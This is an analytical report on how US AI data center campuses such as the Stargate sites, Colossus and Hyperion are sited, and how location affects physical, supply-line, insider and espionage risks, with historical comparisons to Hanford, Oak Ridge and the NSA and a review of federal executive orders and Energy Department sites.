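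SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, is developing the site in Milam County, about 110 km northeast of Austin, and plans to build most of the power generation itself. Crews began clearing the land within days of the announcement. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* calculated that a typical construction pace would finish the site around the start of 2028, but put completion at the end of that year because delays are more likely than early completion. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that OpenAI has since leased more capacity from SB Energy than is planned for all seven Stargate sites combined. An existing partnership may count for as much as an open competition when a developer and site are chosen.

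On-site power may not save time. The Project Jupiter campus in Doña Ana County was to run on its own gas-fired microgrids. *Четыре плана «Б» и все провальные* (2026), a July article in the Russian trade publication ServerNews, reported an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found that trouble supplying gas to the site's fuel cells could delay the project by one or two years.

The New Mexico Supreme Court then unanimously halted Project Jupiter's air permit proceeding and its use of water from a new well (Lopez, *New Mexico Supreme Court pauses Project Jupiter water well drilling*, 2026). Less than four weeks later, in September, the court lifted the halt on the air permit and denied an environmental group's challenge (Salas, *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*, 2026). A month after that, another permit proceeding was running late and the argument over power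 continued (Searchlight New Mexico, *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues*, 2026).

A long delay there would be expensive even if Oracle sent the chips elsewhere. Idle buildings and power equipment cost about $54 million a month per gigawatt, so a finished 2.2 GW campus without electricity would lose about $1.4 billion in a year, enough to pay for extensive fencing and many guards.

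Lordstown has turned out smaller than the announcement suggested. OpenAI said in September 2025 that SoftBank had broken ground and that the data center was on track to begin operating in 2026. In April 2026, Epoch AI found some cleared land in satellite images but no large-scale data center construction. The site is mainly a factory for servers and data center equipment, and the town has banned future data centers.

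These results look poor compared with the dates in the request. Epoch AI estimates that Shackelford County will have no working building in the first quarter of 2027 and about half its planned computing power by the end of the first quarter of 2028. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that the New Mexico site will reach its planned size in the last quarter of 2028, and Milam County will probably finish at about the same time. Vantage had promised its first Shackelford building for late 2026. A Texas state filing now lists February 2027 as the end of construction, and Epoch AI allows another six months for fitting out.

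This slippage matters for security because bidders can miss the dates they promise. A developer that turns down a safer site to get power a year earlier is certain to lose the added safety, but permitting delays may use up that year.

Several of the sites are near military installations. Dyess Air Force Base, which houses long-range bombers, is on the edge of Abilene. Milam County adjoins Bell County, which contains part of the Army's Fort Hood. Lordstown is in the same Ohio county as Youngstown Air Reserve Station. Project Jupiter is in Santa Teresa, on the Mexican border, near Fort Bliss and White Sands Missile Range.

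OpenAI's announcement mentions neither the bases nor the border. A neighboring base does not protect a private campus unless it is assigned to, and it could attract missiles in a war. RAND has scored Abilene against sites on federal land, but the developers did not give that outside assessment as a reason for their choice.

### Why the Abilene expansion ended

The September 2025 announcement included a possible 600 MW expansion near the Abilene campus. Oracle and OpenAI dropped it in March 2026 and moved the planned computing capacity elsewhere.

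Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026) blamed negotiations that dragged on over financing and OpenAI's changing needs. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* collected several other explanations, including winter weather that had disrupted the liquid cooling and put buildings out of action for several days. The Information reported that the real reason was that power for the expansion was still about a year away. By the time it arrived, Nvidia would be selling its next generation of chips, Vera Rubin.

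Oracle called the coverage false and discussed the existing buildings and its wider 4.5 GW agreement with OpenAI, but did not say whether the expansion lease was still going ahead. Sachin Katti, OpenAI's head of compute infrastructure, wrote, without giving a reason, that the company had considered expanding the site further but had decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere.

The explanations are compatible, though some are stronger than others. The new chips explain why OpenAI would not want to commit to a building full of older ones, but not why it left, because it could have waited and installed Vera Rubin at Abilene. The wait for power is a better reason, since other sites might be ready sooner, but money could shorten it. O'Brien reported that the project Microsoft took up next door came with a new 900 MW power plant. Finance and power may therefore have been parts of the same problem,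 because the site needed more generation and somebody had to pay for it.

Microsoft's arrival at Abilene also makes it less likely that OpenAI left for security reasons. Microsoft has at least as much to lose, and would probably have noticed any danger that made OpenAI leave. This is not conclusive, because Microsoft may have different standards or may plan to use the site for less sensitive work.

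The move does not count as a security-driven change, because no source in these reports mentioned attack, theft or foreign control. Katti's wording could still describe dispersal, and moving the capacity did spread OpenAI's computing over more places. The outage may also have reminded the company of the risk of depending so heavily on one location.

Rivalry between chip makers had more influence on who would occupy the space. According to a Bloomberg report summarized by Tom's Hardware, Nvidia paid the developer Crusoe a $150 million deposit to hold the space, then approached Meta about leasing it to keep AMD's chips out of a campus that already used Nvidia's. Meta never confirmed a deal.

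### Memphis and Louisiana

Two campuses outside Stargate got their power in different ways. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, prioritized speed. For its first cluster, in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024, it took over a closed Electrolux factory, so it had a building from the first day. It brought in gas turbines on trailers to run the chips until the grid could supply more power. The company said construction took 122 days.

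Its second Memphis campus, Colossus 2, is now the largest known AI data center. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner and puts the campus's computing power at 1,246 MW, about 50% more than Abilene's. In late 2025, Epoch AI forecast that Colossus 2 would pass 1 GW of total site power in February 2026 and Abilene in July. Abilene probably passed 1 GW around November, about 29 months after land clearing began.

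Meta took a slower route with Hyperion, its campus in Richland Parish, a farming area in northeastern Louisiana. The utility Entergy is building three new gas plants to serve the campus, with a combined capacity of about 2.3 GW, and state regulators approved them in August 2025. Meta has to wait for the plants, but it gets a firm supply without running its own power company. There is little public information on the schedule. The *Gigawatt site inventory* lists the campus as under construction and gives 2027 and 2030 as its main dates, but it is an unsigned online list and therefore weak evidence.

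One company chose an industrial district of a large city, and the other chose farmland far from any major city. Both arranged for very large amounts of gas-fired power. If developers had strong shared views about which surroundings are safest for an AI campus, we would expect them to choose more similar sites. The two companies may also each have strong views but disagree.

### What studies of many sites can show

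Individual projects may be unusual, so researchers have also looked for patterns across many data centers. *Study Reveals What Makes Your Community a Magnet for Data Centers* (Edwards, 2026) describes research in the journal *Cities* on 212 data centers run by 11 major technology companies. The researchers matched each data center with four similar census tracts that had none. (Census tracts are small statistical areas, usually with a few thousand residents.) They then tested which features set the chosen tracts apart.

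The most important factor was the variety of land uses in the area. Data centers were also more likely to be near electrical substations and major roads, and in places with more information technology workers. Extensive fiber networks nearly tripled the odds that a tract had a data center. If five tracts were alike except that one had extensive fiber, and exactly one of the five had a data center, there would be about a 43% chance that it was the tract with fiber and about a 14% chance for each of the others.

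Climate mattered less than the researchers had expected given the cost of cooling. Kijin Seong, a co-author, suggested that companies may consider climate when they choose a state or region, but that land and infrastructure matter more when they compare properties. About 85% of the data centers were in states that offered incentives, but the researchers could not tell from the matching whether the incentives had attracted them.

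None of the factors in Edwards's report concerns security. The reported results do not show whether the researchers tested a security measure and found no effect or never included one. If they never included one, the results cannot show whether security mattered to the companies.

NYU's *Inside the Urban Machine* described a 2026 paper in *Nature Cities* which found that existing urban infrastructure and the legacy of the fossil fuel industry drive the location of US data centers. Rice Business' *Data center location decisions focus on cost and proximity, not job centers* reported on a study that used pre-pandemic data to compare data centers that rent space to many customers with those that cloud companies own. Neither type closely resembles a gigawatt training campus.

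In *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied site selection worldwide using company reports, government documents and news articles from 2015 to 2025 on Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Oracle and Apple. They used a search system to find the passages relevant to each firm's plans, then used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to infer where the firm was likely to expand and what had attracted it there.

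The main attractions were plentiful renewable energy, mature power grids and fiber networks, a climate that helps with cooling, and stable policy. Microsoft and Oracle seemed to follow regulation and tax incentives, while Google and Meta stayed close to renewable power and good network connections. Chen and colleagues did not name security among the factors in their text. Stable policy is the factor closest to security, since a stable government is less likely to seize or interfere with a data center, but they discussed policy mainly as incentives and regulation.

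Their scoring method has a weakness that matters here. Each region gets a score for the tone of the documents, from −1 for negative to +1 for positive, and another for how relevant the documents are. The region's share of the expansion is

**tone × relevance ÷ the sum of tone × relevance over all regions**

Suppose two regions have equal relevance of 0.5 and tone scores of 0.8 and 0.4. The formula gives them probabilities of 67% and 33%. Adding a third region with the same relevance and a tone of −0.4 changes the probabilities to 100%, 50% and −50%. The formula can give impossible results like these unless negative scores are rescaled first. Even when it works, it measures how positively people write about a place, so it misses any country that a company has quietly ruled out. If a newspaper reports fears of espionage, the region's score falls, but readers can't tell from the score that security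 was the cause.

In statistics on existing sites, the direction of cause is often unclear. A substation may have attracted a data center or been built because of it. Both happened at Abilene, where the first substation was there before the AI campus and the 1 GW one went up alongside it. A measured factor can also stand in for an unmeasured one. If companies avoided land beside chemical plants because of the explosion risk, a study that didn't measure that risk might attribute the pattern to land use.

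Matching compares a chosen tract with similar tracts, so it reveals little about choices a company made earlier and on a larger scale. If every firm had ruled out a whole region for security reasons, a comparison within the remaining regions would not detect this. Climate may have dropped out of the *Cities* results for the same reason.

The age of the sites is another limit, because most Stargate campuses are still under construction and a sample of operating data centers mostly reflects older decisions about smaller buildings. A mixture of land uses may suit a cloud data center near a city, but much of the Abilene campus was scrubland.

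The losing bids would be the best evidence of whether security affected the choice of sites. OpenAI has more than 300 proposals, each giving a location and dates for power if the bidder followed the instructions. An outside researcher could rate every site for its exposure to attack, espionage and damaged supply lines, and check whether the winners were safer than losers with similar power, cost and timing. The most telling case would be a safer site chosen over one with earlier power. OpenAI has named the winners but has not published the losing bids.

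## What a remote or rural location does for security

Developers go to the countryside for land, electricity and water at attractive prices (Trock 2026, *Why Are Data Centers Moving Into Rural Areas?*). A remote site also offers some security, because few people live nearby and strangers have little reason to visit. This isolation helps mainly against people who try to enter on foot or by road, and a company can buy most of that protection elsewhere. But a remote campus may rely on power and fiber lines that are easier to cut.

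Moving a data center from a city to the countryside within one country doesn't change the host state, so remoteness affects only the other three concerns. The table lists each effect. The last column is a judgment because there are no measurements.

| Effect of a remote site | Concern it touches | Could hardening replace the gain or make up for the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between fence and buildings | Physical attack, theft | Partly, with stronger walls and shielding |
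| Few neighbors | Physical attack, theft | Mostly, with guards, cameras and shielding |
| Control of approach roads | Physical attack | Mostly, with gates and barriers |
| Distance from other targets | Physical attack | Only partly |
| Few power lines, gas pipelines and fiber routes | Exposed supply lines | Partly, with second routes, stored fuel and spare equipment |
| Slow police and fire response | Physical attack, theft | Mostly, with the company's own guards and fire crew |
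| Large temporary construction workforce | Theft, physical attack | Partly, with background checks and inspections |
| Scarce vetted staff | Theft | Partly, with higher pay and limits on access |
| Easy to find in satellite images | Physical attack | Hardly, since a gigawatt campus is too big to hide |

### Space, neighbors and roads

Open ground between the fence and the buildings gives guards time to react and weakens the effect of an explosion at the fence. A square tract of 1,200 acres, the size of the Stargate site in Shackelford County, would be 2.2 km on each side. If the buildings filled a 1 km square in the middle, an intruder on foot would need about seven minutes to walk the 600 m from the fence to the buildings. A drone flying at 60 km/h would need 36 seconds, so the open ground helps much less against drone attacks like those that damaged Amazon's facilities in the Gulf.

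Cheap land helps security most by making a buffer affordable. Buying 500 extra acres as a buffer costs $5 million at $10,000 an acre, but $500 million at $1 million an acre. The higher figure is about what a 1 GW campus loses in an idle month, and at that price a developer would probably build thicker walls instead. A campus that expands may later fill the buffer with more data halls or a power plant.

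Guards at a site with few neighbors can spot strangers more easily, and an attack there endangers fewer bystanders. Distance also helps protect against attackers who measure the electromagnetic signals that working chips give off, which can sometimes reveal secrets such as encryption keys. These signals fade with distance, so they are harder to measure from across a field than from an adjoining room. IAPS judged that current AI hardware is probably poorly defended against these "side-channel" attacks. In a city, shielding can weaken the signals instead. But *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a Foundation for American Innovation review of widely used standards, found that those standards rarely recommend enough shielding outside classified settings.

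If a campus has only one or two approach roads, guards can check vehicles long before they reach the buildings. However, the company usually can't close a public road, and fire engines coming in and staff going out have to use the same roads.

Distance from other targets protects a data center better than hardening does. A data center next to a refinery or a military base can be damaged by an attack aimed at its neighbor, and walls only limit the damage. But a gigawatt campus is itself a valuable target, and a rural location does not protect it from air attack. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) quotes Brian Levine, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, as saying that data centers can do very little about a bomb dropped by a fighter jet.

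### Supply lines and emergency help

City data centers can often connect to several fiber routes and a dense local grid. A remote campus may have only one practical route for each supply, and longer lines and pipes are harder to watch. The operator can't guard the full length of a pipeline, but it can pay for a second route, store fuel and keep spare transformers.

The clearest recent American case was in a metropolitan area, in Mesa, Arizona, where an explosion and fire in June 2026 damaged a substation that supplies a nearby data center. *Maricopa County Man Indicted For Explosion At Mesa Utility Substation* (Rossmann, 2026) reports that a grand jury has indicted a 23-year-old man, who authorities allege was trying to place an explosive device on the equipment. *Man accused of causing explosion at Mesa SRP substation* (Corrado, 2026) gives the same account. Rossmann put the damage at nearly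 $148,000 and mentioned neither a motive nor an outage at the data center.

An idle 1 GW campus that loses $500 million a month loses $148,000 in 13 minutes, so the repair bill is a poor guide to what an outage could cost. The time needed for repairs matters more. After attacks on four substations in Washington State in December 2022, ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported that replacing the damaged transformers could take up to 36 months. Some data center operators are now building their own substations, according to Bloomberg Government. This puts the transformers inside the site's fence, but the power lines that supply them still run outside it.

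Determined attackers will also travel long distances. In February 2026, a man carrying firearms and explosive materials drove from Albany, New York, to Nevada and crashed into a power facility near Boulder City, according to KTNV's *Power plant attack near Las Vegas shows security vulnerabilities, echoes 2023 incident*. The report does not connect the attack to a data center.

A rural campus may also depend on a utility with weak computer security. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), a think tank report, described most water systems that serve major data center clusters as municipal utilities or rural cooperatives with very few IT staff and outdated control systems. It also cited Littleton, Massachusetts, where hackers linked to the Chinese government spent ten months inside the network of the town's electricity and water utility. The largest data centers can use 5 million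 gallons of water a day, so an attacker who shut down the local water system could stop the cooling without attacking the campus itself. Stored water or a cooling system that needs less water would reduce that risk.

Slow emergency response is easier to fix. The draft SL5 standard allows at most fifteen minutes to respond to an alarm. A patrol car 30 km away that averages 100 km/h takes 18 minutes to arrive, so a campus that remote needs its own guards. Keeping five on duty at all times takes at least 21 full-time employees. If each costs $100,000 a year, the total is $2.1 million, about what a 1 GW campus loses in three hours of idle time. A private fire crew would cost more, but the sum would still be small compared with the value of the equipment.

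### Builders, staff and satellites

A large campus needs thousands of temporary construction workers, and a thinly populated county can supply only some of them. The rest come from elsewhere, often through layers of subcontractors, so the operator may know little about them. A worker could tamper with cables, cooling or power equipment before the chips arrive. IAPS counts such tampering among the neglected ways to attack a data center. The risk increases when the first building opens, because builders then work beside running machines, as they did for about a year at Abilene. Operators can reduce the risk by putting up internal fences and inspecting each building before it opens.

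Two reported incidents at American data center construction sites were ordinary crimes near cities, and neither suggests that construction is more dangerous in remote places. In November 2025, a fired worker at Meta's site in New Albany, Ohio, allegedly threatened a supervisor with a gun hidden in a bag, according to Construction Briefing's *Turner resumes work on Meta’s Prometheus data centre after firearm incident*. The contractor evacuated the site and resumed work later that week. In Loudoun County, Virginia, police arrested three men for allegedly stealing about $100,000 worth of copper wire from a data center under construction, according to Oladimeji (2026) in *Three Men Arrested For Stealing Copper Wire From Virginia Data Center*.

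A running campus needs technicians the operator can trust. The American Security Project found no federal rule requiring background checks for people with access to AI data centers, although commercial clouds that host federal systems must meet federal physical security requirements. At other data centers, the operator mostly decides how strict to be. Where qualified people are scarce, turning down a doubtful applicant can leave a job empty for months, so the operator may be tempted to lower its standards. It can instead pay people to relocate or limit what any one employee can access, though requiring two people to approve sensitive changes takes more staff.

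Remoteness doesn't keep a campus secret either. Epoch AI and the IEA follow construction by satellite. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* described a study that estimated the power, water and floor space of eleven frontier AI data centers in the United States and China. The study put one site in New Carlisle, Indiana, at 751 MW. A campus of this size would stand out anywhere, though a small data center can pass for a warehouse in an industrial district.

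Representative André Carson of Indiana has introduced a bill that would require developers to publicly disclose a proposed site at least 180 days before taking any definitive step, so that residents have time to respond (Carson 2026, *My stance on data centers*). The bill would take away little protection from attack, since anyone can see the finished campus from above.

### Why distance does not stop hackers or insiders

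Hackers can reach a remote campus through its network connection as easily as an urban one. Suppose the model weights take up one terabyte, the scale IAPS gives for a frontier model. An intruder who could send data out at one gigabit per second would need a little over two hours to copy them. If the system let only one gigabyte leave each day, copying them would take 1,000 days. That limit works equally well in any location, and a remote site still needs it.

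RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposed a facility designed to meet SL5, the level meant to stop the most capable states. The design protects the computer system by dividing it into strictly separated parts, connecting them through hardware that passes data in only one direction, and restricting physical access. RAND considers the design possible with existing technology but recommends it mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because limited connectivity and fixed software make it unsuitable for most other uses.

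Isolation is just as weak against insiders, because they are allowed onto the site. The Foundation for American Innovation looked at training sites with one owner and one tenant, and still counted sophisticated insiders among the main threats. It also warned about the network that administrators use to manage the machines, where one compromise can spread through a whole cluster. An insider with access to that network could do great harm without going near the machines.

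It is uncertain how common such cases are. The American Security Project reported that breaches by insiders are five times as frequent as breaches by outsiders. It cited an IBM report on data breaches in general, so the ratio may be quite different at AI campuses.

### A rural campus and a shared city building

Many smaller data centers use colocation, in which several companies rent space in one building and share its power, cooling and network connections. Shah and Feldman (2026) write in the Lawfare article *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* that colocation facilities account for more than 90% of public data centers worldwide but only about a fifth of global computing capacity.

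Shah and Feldman argued that a spy can rent space in a shared data center instead of hacking into it. Another tenant's servers may be inches away. Short-term local contractors regularly replace equipment, and someone with repeated access could plant a listening device or swap in an altered part. Tenants may also be able to exploit flaws in shared software or in the systems that manage cooling. Landlords rarely tell tenants who else is in the building.

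A single-tenant campus has no unknown neighbors, and its operator can set one rule for who enters and what equipment comes in. A shared building in a city has more fiber routes, more technicians nearby and faster police. Even so, the Chicago data facility in RAND's 2024 study had four break-ins in two years.

The single-tenant campus is probably safer from theft because it has one tenant, rather than because of its location. A company can get the same benefit in a city by taking over a whole building, as xAI did with its factory in Memphis. A rural campus can also house several companies. At some Stargate sites, one company develops the buildings, another supplies the computing and OpenAI uses it, so people from several employers may need access. Anthony Ferrante, a former White House cyber official now at the consultancy FTI, told Bloomberg Government that sharing a facility complicates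 responsibility when something goes wrong.

Shah and Feldman described how someone could steal model weights from a neighboring rack, but they gave no example of it happening, so their account can't be used to estimate how often it does. They were mainly concerned with shared buildings overseas.

### Threats and damage so far

Residents who oppose a data center at a hearing or in court can stop it from getting a permit, but they aren't a security threat. They have affected construction much more than any known attack has. The research group Data Center Watch found that opponents blocked or delayed about $98 billion of projects between March and June 2025, according to the Miami Herald's *Data Center Backlash Turns to Threats and Violence as Anger Spreads* (2026).

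The documented threats and violence in the United States have mostly been directed at people:

- In February 2026, police in Troy, Illinois, arrested a man for threatening to shoot a data center developer's employees, according to Heatmap's *How Worried Should Data Center Developers Be About Violence?*.
- In April, someone fired 13 shots into the Indianapolis home of Ron Gibson, a councilmember who had voted for a data center, and left a note reading "No Data Centers." Fortune (2026) reported that Gibson and his 8-year-old son were at home, but neither reported injuries.
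- In May, the treasurer of Saline Township, Michigan, resigned over death threats connected to the Stargate campus there, according to the Miami Herald.
- In Imperial County, California, deputies arrested a 22-year-old for alleged online threats against a developer, as Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *El Centro resident arrested for allegedly making online threats* recorded.

Gizmodo reported that the neighborhood coalition opposing the Indianapolis project condemned the shooting. Police intelligence reports have sometimes failed to separate opposition from violence. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a bulletin that discussed online talk of burning down data centers alongside protests and other activity protected by the First Amendment. Critics quoted in Computing's *US agencies cite 'anti-tech extremism' amid AI backlash* objected that some of the behavior police list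 as suspicious, such as taking photographs, is common at lawful protests.

Direct attacks on AI sites are harder to find. The closest case is from November 2025, when an anarchist cell set fire to the construction site of an AI data center in Meudon, near Paris, according to Lubrano (2026). American Security Project stated that protesters and anti-AI groups have thrown homemade explosives at generators and other outdoor equipment at data centers, but this is weak evidence because it named no site or date and relied on a press article about law enforcement warnings.

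Researchers disagree somewhat about what attacks to expect. Clara Broekaert of the Soufan Center, which studies extremism, told Heatmap that she expects more sabotage but no large rise in violence against people. Yannick Veilleux-Lepage of the Royal Military College of Canada argued in the Miami Herald article that as executives and corporate campuses gain protection, violence moves to easier targets, especially local officials. If that is right, a remote and heavily guarded campus may shift some of the danger to the county board or the nearest substation.

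There are too few known incidents to tell whether rural sites are safer. Mission Critical, a trade magazine, counted only five reported incidents of physical sabotage or equipment theft at data centers between 2006 and 2016. The true number is probably higher, because operators have no general duty to report break-ins. If half of all data centers were rural and the risk were the same everywhere, there would still be a 1 in 16 chance that all five incidents happened at urban sites or all five at rural ones.

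### What experts recommend

Most expert recommendations concern how to design and run a data center. IAPS consulted 21 experts and called for a security standard, research funding, sharing of information about incidents, and fewer Chinese components. The Foundation for American Innovation wants operators to adapt existing federal standards to AI training. The American Security Project proposed minimum federal standards for physical and computer security. It also said backup systems may need to be hundreds of miles apart to survive a regional disaster, which is the closest any of the three came to advice about location. None of them recommended remote land as protection.

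The consultancy BDO gave location more weight, calling data center safety "highly dependent" on it in a discussion of environmental and infrastructure threats. That is professional judgment, as is much of the evidence on physical security. The American Security Project reported that the share of professionals who see physical security as a leading threat rose from 40% in 2024 to 61% in 2026. But the 61% is the AFCOM figure for human threats of all kinds, and it doesn't show whether people in the industry feel safer at rural sites.

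Interest in physical security has grown recently. Greg Parker, who works on data center construction at FTI, told Bloomberg Government that security principles had always existed but nobody had worried about "big boxes sitting in the middle of nowhere." Bloomberg Government also reported that most companies now consider physical security risks when they pick sites, but it did not name a company that had rejected a site or moved a project because of them.

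## Federal and military land: faster building in return for protection

A developer that leases federal land has a single landlord, the federal government, which may already guard the area and can tell its agencies to speed up permits. In return, the government can make security standards, staff checks or limits on foreign investors a condition of signing the lease. This gives it more influence than it has over a site on private land in Texas.

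Building on federal land doesn't always save the developer time. Leasing the land normally requires an environmental review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), while a project on private land may need no such review. Guards can also slow construction. If gate checks took 20 minutes of each worker's ten-hour shift, they would use 3.3% of working time, enough to lengthen a 24-month build by about 0.8 months. If the chips for a 1 GW campus had already arrived, that delay would cost about $400 million. A separate gate for the builders would avoid most of the delay, but it would put the construction area outside the guarded perimeter.

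### Hanford and Oak Ridge

The US government first faced this kind of choice during the Second World War. In December 1942, the Manhattan Project needed somewhere to make plutonium for an atomic bomb. The Army and DuPont, the chemical company that would build the reactors, wrote down what the site had to have:

- at least 100 MW of electricity
- at least 25,000 gallons of clean water a minute
- a hazardous manufacturing area of at least 12 by 16 miles
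- no town of more than 1,000 people within 20 miles of that area
- no main highway or railroad within 10 miles of it
- ground that could bear heavy loads

Unlike OpenAI's request for Stargate sites, this list set minimum distances from other people. It required a tenth of the electricity that a 1 GW campus needs, but 36 million gallons of water a day, about seven times what the largest data centers use.

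Franklin Matthias, an Army engineer, found a suitable site at Hanford in Washington State, where the Columbia River supplied cold water and new federal dams supplied power. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, approved the site in January 1943, and the Army evicted about 1,500 people. The first reactor started up 20 months later. Hanford offered both power and isolation, so the Army did not have to trade one for the other.

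Much of that distance was for safety, because a reactor accident could have spread radioactive material over a wide area. The empty land protected neighbors at least as much as it guarded against spying.

Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which the Army had chosen three months before it drew up the list, was more of a compromise. It had electricity from the Tennessee Valley Authority's dams and water from the Clinch River. It was far from either coast, and ridges separated its plants, so an explosion at one was less likely to damage the next. But it would have failed the Hanford distance rule. The nearby town of Clinton had more than 2,000 people, and Knoxville, with more than 100,000, was about 20 miles away. Groves had first meant to make plutonium at Oak Ridge too, and the danger that an accident would pose to Knoxville was one reason he looked elsewhere.

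Spies got into Oak Ridge despite its isolation. George Koval, a Soviet military intelligence agent, worked there as a radiation safety officer, a job that took him through much of the complex.

### The NSA's move to Utah

The National Security Agency (NSA) later faced a conflict between security and power. Its headquarters at Fort Meade, an Army base in Maryland, already had guards and staff with security clearances. But in 2006 the Baltimore Sun reported that the agency was so close to the limit of its local electricity supply that it had trouble installing new computers.

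The NSA built its next large data center about 3,000 km away, at Camp Williams, a National Guard training site south of Salt Lake City. Officials cited Utah's cheap electricity as a main reason. The building needed about 65 MW, which many utilities could now supply without much trouble. Even so, repeated electrical failures inside the facility delayed its opening by about a year.

The NSA chose the region largely for its power, and kept the site secure by building on another military base. An agency that handles secrets compares power and price only among guarded sites. OpenAI, by contrast, asked its Stargate bidders about power first.

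### The January 2025 order and its replacement

In January 2025, President Joe Biden tried to apply the stricter approach to commercial AI. His executive order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), required the Departments of Defense and Energy to each find at least three sites for frontier AI data centers, which can train models at or beyond the state of the art.

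Security had little part in the choice of land. The order listed ten characteristics for the departments to prioritize, including suitable ground, nearby transmission lines, clean air, fast telecommunications and willing communities. Only the tenth concerned national security, and it covered whether an AI campus would interfere with the government's other national security needs. None of the ten concerned exposure to attack, hostile neighbors or how long armed guards would take to respond.

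The main protections came later, in the choice of developer and in the lease. Applicants would have to propose security measures, including rules for the people and materials entering the site. The departments would then consider those measures as one of 16 factors in picking winners. Of the ten terms that the order set for leases, four dealt with security:

- The company would follow technical standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security, which explicitly covered model weights.
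- It would sign an agreement with the government's AI Safety Institute to test models for national security risks.
- It would report its investors and exclude anyone whom the departments considered a security risk.
- It would work with the government on national security uses of AI and, where appropriate, offer access to its models at market rates or better.

President Donald Trump revoked the order on July 23, 2025, and replaced it with *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), which is much shorter and mostly concerns permits. The table compares the security conditions in the two orders.

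| Condition | January 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security plan from each applicant | Required | Dropped |
| Security measures as a factor in choosing developers | Required | Dropped |
| Security standards that cover model weights | Required in leases | Dropped |
| Government testing of models | Required in leases | Dropped |
| Reporting of investors and exclusion of risky ones | Required in leases | Dropped |
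| Government access to models for national security uses | Required in leases, where appropriate | Dropped |
| Stronger safeguards for computing hardware | Regulations due within a year | Dropped |
| Protection of the military's own sites and work | One of ten site characteristics | Kept in another form |

The surviving condition applies to military bases, where the Defense Department may lease land to data centers "subject to security and force protection considerations." Force protection means keeping the military's own people and facilities safe. The department has reason to keep this control because a commercial campus can threaten a base by bringing in foreign equipment, thousands of builders, and customers the commander didn't choose. The passage on land under the Interior and Energy Departments contains no comparable condition.

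The January terms were weaker than the table may suggest. Most applied only to the extent that the departments judged them consistent with their legal authority and the public interest. The security standards were to come from NIST and existing guidance, but by mid-2026 the government still had not published a full standard for AI data centers. The departments might have met the lease condition with general computer security rules, which do little to protect model weights from a foreign intelligence service.

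The terms also had little time to take effect. The hardware regulations were due in January 2026, almost six months after the revocation. The Energy Department did not ask for bids on its shortlisted sites until autumn 2025, so no winning bidder for them had to accept the terms. Nobody can tell from this episode how much delay the terms would have caused or whether they would have kept developers away.

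The revocation also ended the January order's requirement that developers on federal land match their electricity use hour by hour with new clean power. A gas plant could meet that requirement only if it captured at least 90% of its carbon dioxide. Ending the requirement made gas easier to use, and probably affected how soon data centers could get power more than the loss of the security terms did. A legal commentary in REGlobal described the revoked requirements as concerning diversity, equity, inclusion and climate, a description that omits security.

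The July order offers faster environmental reviews, wider use of existing NEPA exemptions, and possible loans, grants and tax incentives. A project can qualify if it "protects national security," but data centers hardly need that route because a new load of more than 100 MW also qualifies. The order defines data center projects as those that require at least that much. The security route is more useful for other projects the order covers, such as a small factory for electrical parts.

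Agencies can still add security conditions to individual leases, but the order no longer requires them to. Protection therefore depends on what each agency asks for and what the developer will accept.

### The Energy Department's sites

The Energy Department described 16 of its own sites as well suited to rapid data center construction, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026). In July 2025 the department chose four of them to offer to private developers: Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation, the Paducah uranium plant in Kentucky, and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina.

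Paducah has the most detailed plan. Brookfield, an investment firm, will develop and operate a 1.8 GW campus there, and NextEra Energy will supply 2 GW of new gas-fired generation and up to 2.6 GW of batteries. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) puts private investment at more than $100 billion and lists spare transmission capacity, water infrastructure, fiber connections and available land as advantages of the site. It does not mention guards, fences or the protection of AI models.

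The gas plants would have 11% more capacity than the campus needs, well below the 30% to 70% margin the IEA calculated for a reliable on-site gas supply. The grid connection and the batteries help explain the difference. The power service agreement still needs approval from Kentucky's utility regulator.

Federal land has not made Paducah especially quick. The department asked for offers in November 2025 and named its partners eight months later. It expects construction to finish in 2031, about four and a half to five and a half years after that choice. None of the large AI sites that Epoch AI has tracked took that long to reach 1 GW once construction began. The comparison is rough, because Paducah's completion date covers all 1.8 GW and some buildings may open sooner. But the revoked order had aimed for full operation by the end of 2027, at least three years before Paducah is due to finish.

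The plant enriched uranium until 2013, and ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026) reported that the cleanup should last until 2065 and cost about $17 billion. The work includes demolishing buildings and treating a large plume of contaminated groundwater. A developer might prefer an ordinary field with the same power lines, but the department would gain a paying tenant for land that would otherwise stand idle for decades.

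In July 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons, gave the engineering contractor Amentum the right to negotiate a phased lease at Savannah River. The project is therefore at an earlier stage than Paducah. It would have a 1 GW data center and 2 GW of on-site generation, starting with gas and later moving to advanced nuclear reactors.

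Savannah River could offer far more isolation than Paducah. If each site were square, Savannah River's 803 square kilometers would be about 28 km across, and Paducah's 3,550 acres only 3.8 km. A campus in the middle of Savannah River would be some 13 km from the boundary, a distance a drone flying at 60 km/h would cover in about 13 minutes. A plot near the edge would have little of this buffer, but it would be easier for commercial staff to reach and perhaps easier to connect to the grid.

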